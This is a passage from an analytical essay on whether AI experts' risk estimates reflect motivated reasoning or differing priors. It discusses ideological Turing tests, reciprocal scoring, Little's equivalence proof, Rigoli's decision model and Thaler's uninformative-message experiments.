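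But the test may have been too easy. Americans hear about both parties constantly, and 100 words leave little room for mistakes. One reader of the study pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican" convincingly, and that a real Turing test would let the judges ask questions. Mastroianni and colleagues mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, perhaps because faking a view on a particular policy takes more knowledge than faking support for a party.

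The writers could not predict how convincing their own statements would be, so an expert's assurance that they understand the other side is a poor substitute for a test.

### What a score reveals about motive

Suppose AI experts took an ideological Turing test before a debate, and researchers then recorded whether each expert's estimate of the risk changed. Every combination of results would have several possible explanations.

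| | Changed their estimate | Kept their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Found the argument persuasive, or wanted to accept it | Had already weighed the argument, distrusts that kind of argument, or learned it in order to refute it |
| Failed | Deferred to someone they trust, or responded to other news | Had never met the argument, avoided it because it was unwelcome, or understood it but imitated it badly |

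An expert who fails the test and does not change their mind may simply be unfamiliar with the subject, rather than reasoning from a motive. The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with safety concepts. But ignorance can itself have a motive, if someone has avoided reading about a danger because the subject is frightening. Researchers cannot detect that from a test score, because they would need to know why the person had not read about it.

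Passing an ideological Turing test rules out ignorance of the other side's case as the reason an expert keeps an estimate. Like the accurate summaries of 2023, it does not rule out motivated reasoning. A lawyer preparing to cross-examine a witness may know the witness's story thoroughly and have no intention of believing it.

A test score would be strong evidence about motive only if motivated people did much better or much worse than principled ones. Suppose 70% of experts who resist an argument on principle could pass, compared with 60% of those who resist it because they dislike the conclusion. An observer who thought the two explanations equally likely should then give motivated reasoning a probability of 46% after a pass and 57% after a failure. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and the success of strong partisans in 2019 suggests that they may be close.

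*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a much harder test. Experts would question the imitator at length, and the imitator would have to answer every argument they normally make for their own side, without making the other side look irrational. The essay claims that nobody could pass without coming to agree with the view they were imitating. This seems too strong, because people can agree about every argument and still have different priors. A skeptic whose prior for AI catastrophe is 0.1% could answer as someone with a prior of 10% would, and would only need to satisfy the judges.

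The two camps' scores are also hard to compare because one view may be easier to imitate. A reader of a later essay on these tests gave the example of UFOs. An enthusiast can pass as a skeptic by repeating that there has never been any good evidence, while a skeptic posing as an enthusiast has to learn many particular stories. Similarly, a concerned expert could come close to passing as a skeptic by repeating that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while a skeptic would need to know what alignment researchers mean by their technical terms. So a lower average score among skeptics would not show that they had listened less carefully.

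Better evidence of motive might come from comparing how people describe their opponents with and without a reward for accuracy. Caplan noted that a well-designed test removes the temptation to exaggerate, because describing a view accurately makes a person's rejection of it more credible. If an expert passes the test but regularly caricatures the other side in public, ignorance could not explain the caricature. The expert might be engaging in motivated reasoning, but might also be deliberately misrepresenting opponents to win over an audience.

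### Memorised answers

In 2014, the economist Noah Smith objected on his blog, Noahpinion, that people could pass these tests without understanding anything. His example was Austrian economics, a school whose followers reason from the axiom that humans act. Smith copied an explanation of the axiom from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school, and admitted it made no sense to him. He thought if he changed the wording a little, a judge from the Austrian school might well prefer him to a sincere believer who had memorised less.

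He compared this to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. It is debatable whether a rulebook could ever be good enough for general conversation, but Smith thought one for an ideology would be fairly easy to write, because an ideology has a limited number of questions and answers.

One of his readers replied that the same complaint applies to almost every exam. Another explained that mathematics professors deal with it by including a problem too different from the practice problems for students to solve from memory. This is the best reply to Smith, because it accepts that people can memorise answers and changes the test accordingly. The second reader doubted that it would work in every subject.

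An ideological Turing test that asks about new evidence should work for AI risk, where such evidence appears every month. Judges could show participants a safety experiment published that week and ask how a concerned expert or a skeptic would interpret it. Someone who had only memorised the standard arguments would struggle to connect them to the new result. Genuine members of a camp might disagree about the result, so judges would need answers from several of them for comparison.

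### A proper test for the AI debate

In a fair test, the judges would come from the camp being imitated and would not know who wrote each statement. They would see genuine statements mixed with imitations, and the organisers would compare how often the judges accepted each kind. The argument summaries from the 2023 debate do not qualify because nobody judged them blind.

The organisers would also have to decide which version of each view people should imitate. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), the legal scholar Ilya Somin describes running into this problem when he attempted Caplan's test. He points out that anyone imitating a libertarian must choose between one who believes in natural rights and one who thinks free markets make people better off, and that some libertarians will reject whichever version is chosen. AI skeptics are just as varied, since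 some think very capable AI is too far away to worry about, while others expect it this century and think humanity will survive it. Participants should therefore imitate a particular kind of skeptic, and skeptics of that kind should judge the result.

A test with too few judges could make poor imitations look good. Judges who see equal numbers of real and fake statements will be right half the time by guessing. If they can tell the difference 70% of the time, the test would need about 50 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting this. It would need about 200 if they were right 60% of the time. Each camp had eleven people in 2023, and eleven judges could supply 200 judgements by reading about 20 statements each. The statements should come from many writers, or the result would depend on how well a few people can imitate the other side.

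Written statements are no longer enough. Mastroianni and colleagues collected theirs before ChatGPT existed, but a participant today could ask a language model for a convincing statement of either view. Live questioning over the internet would not solve this problem, because a participant could forward the judges' questions to an AI system. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) indicates that such systems can already pass as people in conversation. Voice or video calls would make cheating harder, but experts in a small field would recognise each other. The simplest solution is probably to have participants type their answers in a supervised room without access to AI.

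Live questioning also has drawbacks. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that judges may not know what to ask and that everyone may start to look suspicious. A heated exchange would be especially uninformative. *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, an early organiser's account of these tests, points out that anger is easy to fake because an angry person only has to respond to the last remark. Judges should therefore ask genuine members and impostors the same prepared questions and follow up calmly.

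Even with these precautions, the judges might detect style instead of understanding. The writer Leah Libresco has run a yearly test between Catholics and atheists. One follower of these contests concluded that well-informed participants all know the relevant facts about their opponents, and that judges can then barely tell them apart, using emotion, emphasis and ways of speaking. AI experts are well informed, so a skeptic might fail for sounding too cheerful. Asking judges to explain each decision would help identify these cases.

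No one appears to have published a blind test of this kind on AI risk. Enthusiasts have tried such tests on other subjects. *Ideological Turing Tests*, a list of posts on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, includes a 2015 test on vegetarianism. The closest attempt on AI was a private exercise by Liron Shapira, who argues in online debates that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Before debating the economist Robin Hanson, a skeptic, in 2024, Shapira practised answering as Hanson would. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he admits that this "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate" what Hanson said.

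Shapira's exercise had no judges or score, but it suggests a useful alternative. A participant could write how a particular opponent would answer a set of questions, and the opponent could answer them separately. Readers who don't know who wrote which set would then compare the substance of the answers, so the participant would not have to imitate anyone's writing style.

### Predicting the other camp's forecasts

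A numerical version of the test needs no judges. Participants predict the other camp's median forecast, and researchers compare the prediction with the real one. FRI collected such predictions in its 2022 tournament, but mainly as a way to reward careful thinking about the distant future, since nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 for decades.

It used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. The closer these predictions were, the higher they scored. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, bonuses went to people who predicted other participants' views accurately and wrote persuasive explanations. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* defends the method as a way to measure skill on topics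 that "resist objective scoring".

Reciprocal scoring seems to make people think harder. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive no reward for accuracy, to earn money for forecasting accurately, or to earn money for predicting what a group of superforecasters had said. The third group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of the unrewarded group, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those of the group paid for accuracy. The third group also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the group paid for accuracy. But they were predicting the views of a separate group of proficient forecasters, not of people who disagreed with them.

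In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted others' views well tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, including AI. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. They predicted the experts' views about as well as the experts themselves did, so by a standard like Brand and colleagues' relative criterion, the superforecasters passed and the experts did less well.

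This is not clear evidence that the skeptical side understood the concerned side better than the reverse. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, which would make their views easy for insiders to predict and hard for outsiders. The scores also covered nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the experts included people from those fields who were not especially worried about AI.

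In a finding more specific to the AI debate, Karger and colleagues reported that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. People often assume that others think much as they do, which would lead those with high estimates to guess too high. Skeptics should then guess too low, and which side appears to make the larger error may depend on how researchers measure it.

The AI experts' actual median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. If everyone's guess about that median fell a third of the way from it towards their own opinion, in log-odds, a concerned participant at 25% would guess 6.4% and a skeptic at 0.1% would guess 1.0%. The concerned participant's error would be larger in percentage points (3.4 against 2.0) but the skeptic's would be larger in log-odds (1.14 against 0.79), even though both had let their own opinion influence the guess to the same degree.

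Being good at predicting other people's opinions about 2100 may reveal little about who is right, although some readers have taken the link between high reciprocal scores and low estimates as a sign that the low estimates are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-range forecasts against what had happened, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

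Someone can also predict a median correctly without knowing the reasons behind it. Anyone can now look up the medians from 2022 and 2023, which is the simplest form of Smith's problem of memorised answers. In a harder version, participants would predict, before the other camp's answers were public, how that camp's estimate would change after a particular event, such as a change of mind among well-known alignment researchers. To predict these answers across a range of events, a skeptic would have to know what the other camp counts as evidence, as well as how worried it is.

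## Little's proof that motives and priors can look the same

Changes of mind, argument ratings and Turing test scores can all be explained with or without motivated reasoning. Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proved that for one simple kind of motive, collecting more of the same data would not show which explanation is right. In *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025), he shows that a person whose wishes distort their beliefs has a "fully Bayesian equivalent", an imaginary person who has no such wishes, starts from a different prior and reports exactly the same beliefs. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace awareness of the problem back at least to Koehler's 1993 study of parapsychologists and their critics.

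### A compromise between accuracy and comfort

Little's *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (2022), an early note on the same research, sets out the model, which uses Kunda's two kinds of goal. People want to be accurate, but they also find some beliefs more pleasant than others, so they settle on a compromise between the two.

Take an expert who is considering whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Let q be the honest probability, which the expert would reach without any wishes, and let p be the probability the expert ends up believing. Believing p instead of q has a cost in accuracy. Little uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two possible outcomes, the cost is:

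p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This penalty is zero when p equals q and rises as they move apart. The comfort or discomfort of the belief is v × p, where v is negative for someone who wants the catastrophe claim to be false and positive for someone who wants it to be true. The expert adopts the p that maximizes v × p minus the penalty.

The equivalence holds only if v depends on the outcome alone and does not change with the evidence. When evidence arrives, the honest probability must change by Bayes' rule, and the motive must then distort the updated probability once. *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition* (Bronnikov, 2025) restates the model and applies the motive separately to the honest prior and the honest posterior.

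The model does not assume that people actually do this arithmetic. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), which contains an earlier version of the model, treats such calculations as a first approximation to any process in which accuracy and a directional motive both matter.

Suppose the honest probability is 10% and v is −1.61. Believing the honest figure would cause 0.161 units of discomfort and no loss of accuracy. Believing that the risk is zero would remove the discomfort but reduce accuracy by 0.105. The total of discomfort and inaccuracy is lowest, at 0.083, when the believed probability is 2.2%.

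### Turning the wish into a prior

At the best compromise, lowering p a little further would cost as much in accuracy as it gained in comfort. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

log-odds of p = log-odds of q + v

The wish therefore adds a fixed amount v to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^v, here 0.2.

Evidence also adds an amount to the log-odds, namely the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, L. After seeing the evidence, the expert reports a belief whose log-odds are:

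log-odds of q + ln L + v

We can add these terms in any order, so we can just as well group the wish with the prior:

(log-odds of q + v) + ln L

This is Bayes' rule for someone with no wishes whose prior log-odds were already lower by 1.61. The grouping works for any L, so the two people will also agree after any further evidence. With more than two outcomes, the wish multiplies each outcome's honest probability by a factor specific to that outcome. Rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the equivalent person's prior.

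Little points out that a wish has the same mathematical form as evidence. An expert whose wish multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1/5 ends up with the same belief as an honest person who has seen one extra piece of reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/5.

In the table, a warning sign has a probability of 0.6 if catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and the ratio for its absence is 1/2.

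| | Honest probability | Expert with the wish | Unmotivated person with a 2.2% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After one warning sign | 25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| After no sign | 5.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| After five independent signs | 96.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The expert with the wish even passes the test for drift. Someone at 2.2% should expect to see the sign 20.9% of the time. Their belief would be 6.25% after seeing the sign and 1.1% after not seeing it, and the average of these, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2.2%. The skeptic who halved the likelihood ratio of every warning failed this test if the true ratios were known. This expert passes because the wish lowers the belief by the same amount before and after the evidence.

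The same reasoning applies to people who are concerned about AI catastrophe. If someone's honest probability is 10% and a wish to be proved right multiplies the odds by 5, they will report 35.7% before the sign and 62.5% after it. An unmotivated person whose prior was 35.7% will report the same two numbers.

In the voter model in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022), directional motives lead voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs, and make those beliefs respond less to how well a politician performs. The AI example looks similar in percentage points, since one sign raises the honest probability by 15 points and the expert's by only 4, but the two shifts are equal in log-odds.

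The assumption that the wish distorts the expert's estimate only once is important. If the expert started from the distorted 2.2%, updated it to 6.25% and then distorted it again, the result would be 1.3%. The expert would have become less worried after an alarming sign, which an unmotivated person who agreed about the sign's likelihood ratio could not do.

### Distrust of climate scientists

The equivalence also holds for beliefs about sources. Suppose the same expert hears a warning from a source that has a 50% chance of being reliable. As in the death penalty example, a reliable source is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. An unmotivated person who starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe should now think the source is 26.5% likely to be reliable. The expert with the wish arrives at 19%, because trusting the source would make catastrophe seem more likely. An unmotivated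 person who starts at 2.2% also arrives at 19%. Little's 2019 paper describes a political version, in which someone who likes a politician reads that she is corrupt and concludes that the newspaper is biased.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath found this ambiguity in a large body of research on climate opinion, which they reviewed in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). US Democrats tend to accept that human activity is a main cause of climate change, and Republicans are much less likely to. A popular explanation was that people reject information that contradicts what they already believe. Druckman and McGrath argued that the findings fit equally well with people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. A Republican who dismisses a report by climate scientists may be protecting a political identity or may sincerely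 consider the scientists unreliable. A study that records only the dismissal cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Sending the same message through someone the Republican trusts might not show whether the obstacle was distrust of scientists or motivated reasoning. The Republican could accept the message because they trust the messenger, or because hearing it from a fellow Republican makes the belief more comfortable to hold.

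Measuring people's priors has changed how researchers interpret some findings. Some psychologists had argued that the most sophisticated reasoners are the most biased, because they are the best at defending their party's position. *Reasoning about climate change* cites correlational work in which the link between sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the climate. More reflective people gave those beliefs more weight when they judged new information, which can be rational, as the death penalty example showed.

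### Where the equivalent prior comes from

Critics could object that some Bayesian equivalents would need priors too strange for anyone to hold. If the honest probability of catastrophe were 10% and wishful thinking divided the odds by 10,000, the equivalent Bayesian would need a prior of about one in 90,000. Someone who reports such a figure may seem more likely to be in denial than to have started with that prior.

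This objection works when there is a record to compare the prior with. A smoker who puts their risk of lung cancer at one in 90,000 contradicts a great deal of data. AI catastrophe has no such record, so an observer who dismisses a prior of 2.2% as implausible is mostly comparing it with their own prior, which wishes may have shaped too. The objection is stronger against the skeptic who began the 2023 debate at one in a hundred million, but that person's trouble keeping track of the zeroes in small probabilities explains the number at least as well as denial does.

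A more serious objection is that earlier motivated reasoning might have produced the equivalent prior. An expert who updates correctly from 2.2% today may have reached 2.2% through years of wishful reading. *Reasoning about climate change* accepts that political identity can influence priors in this way. But it points out that an effect of identity that disappears once researchers control for priors is not positive evidence of politically motivated reasoning, since people who want to be accurate could produce the same data.

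The expert's past reasoning may have been as biased as the critic suspects, but their response to today's evidence gives no reason to think so, because an unbiased Bayesian with a suitable prior would have responded the same way. If the motive was already present, earlier estimates would not reveal it either, because such a Bayesian would have matched those too. For the same reason, an expert cannot cite a consistent series of updates as proof that they have no motive.

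### What the proof does not cover

Little and Nunnari call a motive that affects only priors "nearly impossible to detect by any design", because it leaves people's responses to any sequence of information unchanged. To detect it, researchers need to know something besides those responses.

An observer might know the person's prior from before the motive existed. If an expert gave 10% the day before joining an AI company and 2.2% the day after, with no relevant news in between, no single prior would fit both answers. In practice, a new job brings new information and colleagues, so the comparison would rarely be this clean. Asking for a prior at the start of a study is less useful, because the motive has already lowered it to 2.2% by then.

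Researchers can also assign the motive at random, so that honest priors are equal on average across groups. Or they can choose evidence for which they know in advance how a Bayesian would respond, as in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), where the messages carry no information about whether their source is truthful.

A measured prior is more useful when the correct likelihood ratio is known, because researchers can then calculate what the person's posterior should be. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark and found little evidence that analytic thinkers deviated from it more in their party's favor than other people did. Their beliefs were generally closer to the benchmark. This kind of test can detect when someone discounts unwelcome evidence, but Little's expert would pass it, because 6.25% is the correct posterior for someone whose prior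 is 2.2%.

Some motives fall outside the proof because they concern the belief itself instead of the outcome. Bronnikov notes that if people care about the shape of their beliefs, it is easy to find responses with no Bayesian equivalent. Suppose an expert doesn't mind whether catastrophe is coming but dislikes being unsure. In one version Little describes, this dislike could double the expert's log-odds. If the expert would otherwise have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% before the warning sign and 25% after it, the motive would change those figures to 1.2% and 10%. An unmotivated person who started at 1.2% would reach only 3.6% after the same sign. The expert has responded to a likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were 9, and anyone who knew the correct ratio could see the mistake.

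It may also help to look at how people reach their conclusions. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which studies AI systems that analyse data, argues that researchers must examine the intermediate steps because both kinds of reasoning can produce final outputs that look the same. With human experts, researchers mostly see only the steps the experts choose to report. The participants in the 2023 debate wrote down many of their reasons, but someone who had looked only for reassuring reasons could have given equally sensible ones.

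### Motives that act on evidence or attention

Other researchers instead model the motive as changing how people interpret evidence. In a discussion by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, people's political outlook determines the likelihood ratio they give to new evidence. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), the motive similarly changes how people perceive the information they receive. These motives do change how far people update, but an observer must know the right likelihood ratio to detect them. Otherwise, a Bayesian with a different opinion of the evidence will fit the data equally well.

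Little and Nunnari study a motive that acts on attention, and their approach doesn't require knowing the right likelihood ratio. The order in which a Bayesian learns two facts doesn't affect their final belief, even if one fact changes the meaning of the other. Order does matter for an expert who ignores half of all technical results that they know to be alarming. If this expert learns in advance that a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 supports the case for catastrophe, the result will raise their log-odds of catastrophe by 0.55 on average. If they study the result first and then learn which side it supports, their log-odds will rise by the full 1.10.

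To test for this kind of filtering, Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans six real state ballot proposals, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Participants saw which party's politicians supported each proposal and read a reason for or against it, in random order. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present either party as in favour.

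The results included several patterns that observers often take for motivated reasoning. Participants rated reasons that agreed with their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party influenced their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But people who sincerely trusted their party's judgement would also behave like this. If partisanship had been filtering the reasons, endorsements should have mattered more when they came first, and they did not. (A second study, in which people had to argue for a side, did find an order effect.)

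Order effects are imperfect evidence of a motive, because people generally remember the first and last things they hear better than those in between. The test would also miss a motive that influenced beliefs only through the prior.

### Rigoli's model of belief as a decision

In *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026), the psychologist Francesco Rigoli presents a model in which motives act after people have processed the evidence. People first unconsciously calculate a posterior that their motives don't affect. They then choose what to believe, also unconsciously, by weighing the consequences of each belief if it is true and if it is false. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because of what one stands to gain if God exists. Rigoli thinks people choose many of their beliefs this way.

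Rigoli gives the example of an oil company head who would lose a great deal by wrongly accepting climate change. Suppose a correct belief is normally worth 5 and a mistaken one 2. Someone with these values will accept climate change whenever its honest probability is above 50%. If wrongly accepting it is instead worth −10 to the executive, they will accept it only above 83%. At an honest probability of 75%, most people would believe in climate change, while the executive would believe it was a hoax.

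The executive's choice of belief depends only on the benefits and drawbacks of holding each one, not on which they hope is true. If we add 100 to the value of a world without climate change, whichever belief the executive holds, both options improve by the same amount and the choice stays the same. In Little's model, by contrast, the pleasure of believing something directly raises the probability a person assigns to it. If pleasant outcomes are also pleasant to believe in, the result is wishful thinking.

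Researchers could therefore test for wishful thinking by changing how good or bad an outcome would be, but to detect Rigoli's kind of bias they would have to change how bad a mistake would be. The models can even predict opposite biases in the same expert. Wishful thinking would lead a concerned researcher who dreads catastrophe to underestimate its likelihood, but in Rigoli's model the same researcher would overestimate it if they felt that missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm.

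Rigoli argues that the evidence favours the second kind of bias. Studies of whether people overestimate the probability of pleasant outcomes have had mixed results, while the fewer studies on the costs of error are more consistent. In one, by Harris and colleagues, people estimated how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could put up a fence in response than when he could do nothing. The orchard was equally dangerous either way, so a Bayesian should have given the same answer. But participants may have exaggerated on purpose to make sure the father built the fence, which would make their answers strategic rather than motivated in Kunda's sense. AI experts who expect governments to act on their estimates might do the same.

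The problem of equivalent priors still partly applies to Rigoli's model. If researchers record only which side the executive takes, an unmotivated person with a fifth of the executive's prior odds will change sides at the same point. The model is easier to distinguish from Bayesian updating when the costs change but the evidence does not. In another of Rigoli's examples, someone who badly wants a friend's admiration learns that the friend looks down on climate skeptics. This person may become more inclined to accept climate change even if they think the friend knows nothing about the climate.

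According to Rigoli, a model without motives cannot explain a backfire effect, in which people who hear a message against their view become more confident in that view. Druckman and McGrath think some models without motives can explain it. For example, a skeptic who believes AI companies issue warnings mainly when their products are disappointing could rationally become less worried after hearing a warning. So even a change in the unexpected direction is evidence of a motive only if the observer knows what the person thinks of the source.

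### Panels with different stakes and priors

People's stakes in AI are rarely independent of their priors. Suppose the AI company employees on a panel report a 2.2% risk of catastrophe, and the independent researchers report 10%. Perhaps everyone's honest estimate was 10%, and the employees' interests reduced their odds to a fifth of what they would have been. Or perhaps the employees honestly thought the risk was 2.2%, which is why they were willing to take the job. Under either explanation, if both groups then see a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 3, the employees will move to 6.25% and the independent researchers to 25%.

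Adjusting statistically for the members' priors would not help, because the difference between the groups' posteriors would disappear in both cases. If the employees' interests had affected their posteriors through their priors, the adjustment would remove that effect too.

The organisers could learn more by comparing people with similar stakes. If two employees with the same job and the same shares report 1% and 20%, their shared financial interest cannot easily explain the difference, though it may influence one of them more than the other. The employee who reports 20% probably didn't reach that estimate out of concern for the share price, but might have other motives, such as the self-importance that Seymour sees in insiders' warnings.

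Several explanations fit the estimates in the 2023 debate. At the start, the median skeptic's estimate was 0.10% and the median concerned participant's was 25%, so their odds differed by a factor of 333. If both had an honest estimate of 1.8%, the gap could come entirely from wishes that changed their odds by a factor of 18 in opposite directions. It could also come from the skeptic's wishes alone if the honest estimate was 25%, from the concerned participant's wishes alone if it was 0.10%, or from different priors without any wishes. As long as wishes worked as they do in Little's model, both participants would respond to new evidence in the same way in all four cases, however long the debate lasted.

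## Thaler's test with messages that carry no news about their source

If wishful thinking and an honest prior can produce the same response to evidence, then to tell them apart researchers need evidence that every unbiased person should respond to in the same way, whatever their prior. The economist Michael Thaler found a way to provide such evidence in *The Fake News Effect* (2024).

### How the test works

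Participants first guess a number, such as the percentage of children with a certain leukaemia who survive for at least five years. Thaler asks for their median guess, the figure they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A computer then picks one of two news sources at random, without revealing which. True News always sends a correct message, and Fake News always sends an incorrect one. The message says the answer is either greater or less than their guess. Participants then state how likely the message is to have come from True News, and may revise their guess.

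Because the guess is a median, all four combinations of source and answer are equally likely from the participant's point of view.

| | Answer is above the guess | Answer is below the guess |
|---|---|---|
| True News | 25%, message "greater" | 25%, message "less" |
| Fake News | 25%, message "less" | 25%, message "greater" |

True News sends the message "greater" when the answer is above the guess, and Fake News sends it when the answer is below the guess. Each of these cases has a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a Bayesian who gave True News a 50% chance before the message should still do so afterwards. The same is true of the message "less".

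This holds for any prior, because each message refers to the participant's own guess. Someone who guesses 20% and someone who guesses 80% should both answer 50%. In the death penalty example, people could reasonably doubt a study whose conclusion they found improbable. In Thaler's test, the two messages are equally surprising, so participants don't have that reason to doubt one more than the other.

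Like Little, Thaler adds a motive to Bayes' rule as if it were one more piece of evidence:

log-odds of True News after the message = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m_true − m_false)

The two m terms measure how attractive the participant finds the idea that the source is truthful and the idea that it is untruthful, given the message. The number φ measures the participant's susceptibility to motivated reasoning and is zero for a Bayesian. The design makes the first two terms on the right equal to zero, so only the motive term remains. If that term is 0.2 after a welcome message and −0.2 after an unwelcome one, the participant will put the probability that the source is truthful at 55% after the first and 45% after the second.

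No honest prior can produce that gap, so Little's equivalence proof does not apply to this design. But a wish that affects beliefs only once, as in Little's model, would not produce a gap either, because the stated median would already reflect it. Thaler's test can detect a wish only if it affects beliefs again when the message arrives.

### Party, performance and good news

In *The Fake News Effect*, people put more trust in messages that suited their politics, on subjects such as gun laws, climate change, immigration and income mobility. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same design to compare three kinds of welcome message. Some messages favoured the participant's political party, some were about how well the participant had done on earlier questions, and some were good or bad news about the world, such as changes in infant mortality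 or global poverty. The two online experiments, run in 2019, included 1,050 and 508 Americans who had passed attention and comprehension checks.

The table gives the gap in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns divide participants by whether their first guess was wrong in the welcome direction or the unwelcome one.

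| Subject of the message | Everyone | Guess erred in the welcome direction | Guess erred in the unwelcome direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 5.3 (0.8) | 7.5 (1.0) | 0.4 (1.2) |
| Own performance | 8.5 (2.7) | 11.8 (3.3) | 3.1 (4.2) |
| Good news about the world | −0.2 (0.7) | −0.7 (1.7) | −0.8 (1.3) |

(The last two figures in the bottom row leave out political topics.)

People trusted messages that favoured their party or flattered them, but they did not trust good news more than bad. According to *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020), which also uses this test, only men systematically favoured flattering messages about their performance, while men and women were about equally biased on politics.

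The last row also helps to distinguish wishful thinking from confirmation bias. Optimists didn't trust optimistic messages about leukaemia or poverty, but they should have if people simply preferred messages that pushed them further in the direction they already leaned.

A trust gap pushes opposing partisans' beliefs further apart even though the messages are uninformative. On average across the two messages, a gap of 5.3 points raises the probability someone gives to the welcome answer from 50% to 52.65%. An opposing partisan moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Nearly all of the political effect came from people whose guesses already erred in their party's favour, so the most one-sided participants were also the most likely to become more so. Overconfidence can grow in the same way, since a person who treats a wish as evidence becomes more certain without learning anything.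 About 58% of participants had overestimated their own performance before they saw any message.

Participants' revised guesses showed the political bias less clearly than their trust ratings did. Most people moved their guess towards the message's claim, which a Bayesian would not have done, and were only slightly more likely to do so when it favoured their party. Ratings and beliefs can diverge much further. *Bayesian or biased?* describes an experiment in which Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research lower than other people did, but substantially raised their estimate of their own risk.

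Thaler found no effect for good news, which matters for AI because people often accuse skeptics of believing what is comforting. Thaler surveyed another 470 people, and most expected good news to make people happier but not to bias them. If the experimental result also holds for AI, loyalty to a camp and pride in one's own judgement would be more plausible sources of bias than hope. But the good news in these experiments was about strangers. An AI catastrophe would kill the skeptic too, and other research Thaler cites found that people are too optimistic about their own future.

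### Honest errors that could look like motives

The test depends on participants stating their true median. Someone who privately sees a 60% chance that the answer is above their stated guess should trust a "greater" message at 60% and a "less" message at 40%, even without motivated reasoning. A political gap of 5.3 points could therefore appear if people privately gave a 52.65% chance, instead of 50%, to the answer being on their party's side of their guess. That error is small, but it would have to run in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans.

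This could happen if people tone down their guesses to avoid sounding extreme. A Republican who believes that refugees commit a great deal of crime might state a more moderate figure, and then sincerely find "greater" more believable than "less". People with the most partisan beliefs would have the most to tone down, which would fit the table. Careless mistakes are a less likely explanation, because someone who accidentally typed a figure too favourable to their party should then have trusted the unfavourable message more.

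Thaler reduced the temptation to misstate a guess by paying for accuracy. Participants received $3, and a higher score gave them a better chance of winning another $10. They lost points in proportion to the distance between their guess and the right answer. Under this rule, raising a guess improves the expected score as long as the answer is more likely to be above the guess than below it, so a participant's best guess is the median of their beliefs about the answer.

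A different rule rewarded honest probabilities about the source, but participants lost little by exaggerating slightly. Under the usual version of this rule, someone who believes 50% but reports 60% loses an average of one point out of 100, which was worth about a cent. Some participants may have accepted that loss to show support for their party. They would then have been expressing loyalty rather than engaging in motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense.

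Researchers must also know which answer each side wants. Thaler assumed, for example, that Democrats would like to hear that gun deaths fell after new gun laws and that Republicans would like to hear that they rose. If such an assumption is wrong for some participants, their answers will partly cancel out everyone else's. A result of zero could therefore mean that participants had no motive or that the researchers misjudged what they wanted to hear.

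Uninformative messages can change beliefs for reasons unrelated to wishes. In *Expectation Formation under Uninformative Signals*, Kieren and Weber (2020) had participants watch a series of payoffs from a simulated investment and judge whether it was good or bad. High payoffs were more common if it was good and low ones if it was bad, but the middle payoff was equally likely either way. Participants still changed their estimates by an average of 2.2 percentage points after a middle payoff, compared with 7.5 after an informative one. They became more optimistic if the middle payoff was a small gain and more pessimistic if it was a small loss, whereas wishful thinking would have made them more optimistic in both cases.

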